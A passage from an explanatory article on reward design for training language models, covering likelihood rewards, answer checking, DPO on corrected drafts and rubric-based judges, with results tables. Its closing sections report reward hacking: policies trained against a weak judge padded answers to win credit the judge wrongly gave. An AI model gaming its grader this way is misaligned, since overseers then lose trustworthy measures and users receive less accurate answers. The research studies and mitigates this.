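The first part makes useful reasoning more common, and the second raises the probability of the reference answer, as SFT does. The model doesn't have to write an answer during training, because one pass over the reference answer is enough to score the reasoning.

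Rewarding the probability of the reference answer instead of its logarithm changes what the model learns. Suppose a model can narrow a problem down to three results, which are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Rewarding the probability teaches it always to give the first result. Rewarding the log-probability teaches it to give the three in those proportions, as a perfect imitator would. The most likely answer from the model trained on log-probability is still right 50% of the time, but an answer drawn at random from it is right only 38% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$).

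The pattern is the same on MATH, a set of competition problems. Kwiatkowski's team tested two models with about 3 billion parameters, which generated answers either by taking the most likely token at each step or by sampling at random.

| Training | Llama 3.2: most likely | Llama 3.2: sampled | Qwen 2.5: most likely | Qwen 2.5: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 16.6% |
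| SFT on answers without reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 42.7% | 41.4% | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| Probability of the reference | 44.2% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Log-probability of the reference | 43.3% | 34.7% | 56.8% | 44.2% |

All three rewards worked about equally well when the model gave its most likely answer. SFT did badly because it taught the models to state a result without working it out.

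The probability reward mostly failed on long answers. If a model gives each token of a 300-token reference a probability of 0.8, the whole text has a probability of about $10^{-29}$, which leaves almost no reward to learn from. The log-probability reward matched SFT at predicting the references, but the reasoning almost disappeared. Llama's reasoning on mathematical proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, so the method had effectively become SFT. A penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning longer but made the predictions worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which a related reward beat SFT after about ten times as much training.

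They did not test a learned reward model or ask people to judge the long answers. Their study therefore shows that a likelihood reward can replace answer checking in maths, but not that it can replace human preferences. Chang's experiments provide the more direct comparison with learned rewards.

### Checking only the final answer

In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final result with the reference and ignore everything before it:

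$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ ends in the reference result} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this reward, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every successful attempt, relative to the failed ones, by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. The reference determines which answer counts as correct, and the starting model determines the relative probabilities of the different ways to reach it. A persuasive tone doesn't increase the reward, whereas it can in training on human approval.

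But a reward based only on the final answer gives full credit to a correct answer reached by a bad method. A model asked to simplify 16/64 could cross out the two sixes and get the correct answer, 1/4, but this method would fail on almost any other fraction. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that such a reward gives no information about the quality of the reasoning, and describes work that also penalises spurious steps. The check must also be thorough. When Wen's team based the reward for programs on only the two easiest tests, many faulty programs earned it.

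A model also has to succeed sometimes to learn from a reward that gives every failed attempt 0. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 32 attempts contain a success only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, every attempt scores 0 and the update doesn't favour any of them. The log-probability reward can still distinguish between failed attempts, because some make the right result more likely than others.

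### Corrected drafts

Answer checking needs a known result, but an annotator can improve a draft on any subject. Suppose that a model writes "The museum reopens on 21 June, with free entry for the first week", and an annotator changes the date to 12 June. A developer can use the corrected sentence both as a reference answer and as the winner of a comparison with the draft:

$$L(\pi) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{corrected}, \text{draft}) - \alpha \log \pi(\text{corrected} \mid x)$$

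The weight $\alpha$ sets how much imitation matters. Comparing the two versions is unusually precise because most of what they share cancels. The words after the date don't cancel exactly in the DPO loss, though, because a language model's predictions for them depend on the date.

However, Razin and colleagues found that DPO is most likely to make a preferred answer less probable when it closely resembles the rejected one, as it does after a light correction. The imitation term counteracts this. A corrected answer also keeps whatever the annotator didn't change, such as the draft's failure to mention the roof repairs, and imitation then reinforces it.

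Stiennon and colleagues used labelers' edits only to test their reward model. They found that it could recognise many of the corrections, but they did not test how well a model learns from them.

### Giving the judge a reference or a checklist

A judge who doesn't know the right answer can read a reference before scoring. The policy can then earn a high score with different wording, as long as the judge recognises that the content is the same. But a judge who trusts a faulty reference will mark down answers that correct it.

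Another option is to turn the reference into a checklist, often called a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$, and the judge sets $c_j$ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if not:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One of their questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The reference is a single sentence that names ethanol. The checklist's seven criteria cover points such as the polarity of the two liquids and the role of solubility constants. The language model that wrote the checklist must have added most of these, so the reference determines less of the reward than it might seem to.

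With the training weights Gunjal's team used, naming the right liquid, ethanol, accounts for 19% of the total score. An answer that named the wrong liquid but met every other criterion would score 0.81, while a short answer that named ethanol and avoided the one listed mistake would score 0.36. In the team's best version, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score from 1 to 10 instead of using a fixed formula.

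### An open pipeline from references to reinforcement learning

Developers can train on different targets one after another. OLMo 3, for example, went through DPO and then further reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* instead uses reference answers as an input to the judgments.

| Stage | Target | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of Qwen 2.5 7B | The next token | Existing text |
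| Collecting references | One answer per question | Public datasets in medicine and science |
| Writing checklists | 7 to 20 criteria per question | GPT-4o or o3-mini, shown the reference |
| Reinforcement learning | A high score for the model's own answers, 16 per question | GPT-4o-mini, shown the checklist |

The policy never imitates the references in this pipeline. To find out what each part contributed, Gunjal and colleagues trained several versions on 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench and tested them on another 1,000. This benchmark scores answers against checklists written by physicians.

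| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge sees only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees the reference | 31.7% |
| Judge sees a checklist that a language model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| Judge sees a checklist that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge sees a checklist that o3-mini wrote from the reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge the reference added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a checklist added another 4.2. The paper states that even its weakest checklist version significantly outperformed the judge that saw the reference, but the difference was only 0.3 points. The reference also improved the checklist. In a separate test, six models wrote checklists without the reference. The checklists from o3-mini led to a score of 32.4%, and those from GPT-4o led to the highest score, 34.2%.

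In further ablations of the checklist, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference, possibly because a language model is poor at predicting which mistakes matter. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. The full method, apparently unchanged, scored 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

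GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored too high. HealthBench also uses checklists, which suits models trained on them. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, provides more independent evidence. The best checklist version scored 7% higher on it, in relative terms, than the version whose judge saw only the question and answer.

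### What changed with a better judge

The same company, Scale AI, later tested how much the results depend on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions. They used either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and kept the other settings the same. A panel of three stronger models then checked the criteria that each policy's judge had marked as newly satisfied.

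| Judge during training | Medicine: new credits that the whole panel rejected | Science: new credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the better judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out about a similar test that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount can't explain such a divergence. The policy must have learned to produce answers that the judge overrated by more than usual.

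Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required claim, or covered the right topic without making the right point. Each kind of mistake accounted for roughly a third of the cases.

Better judging solved only part of the problem. Strong judges preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model when they used the checklists, but preferred the original when they scored the answers without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the checklist weights were positive, and most of the gains came from criteria that rewarded including something. A policy could therefore gain points by adding claims, without losing any for false claims that no criterion covered.

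*Rubric Dropout* hides randomly selected criteria at each training step, so the checklist that the policy optimises keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty checklists before reinforcement learning begins. Of the two methods, only repair could lead to a penalty for a false claim that no criterion covers, and only if the missing criterion is added.
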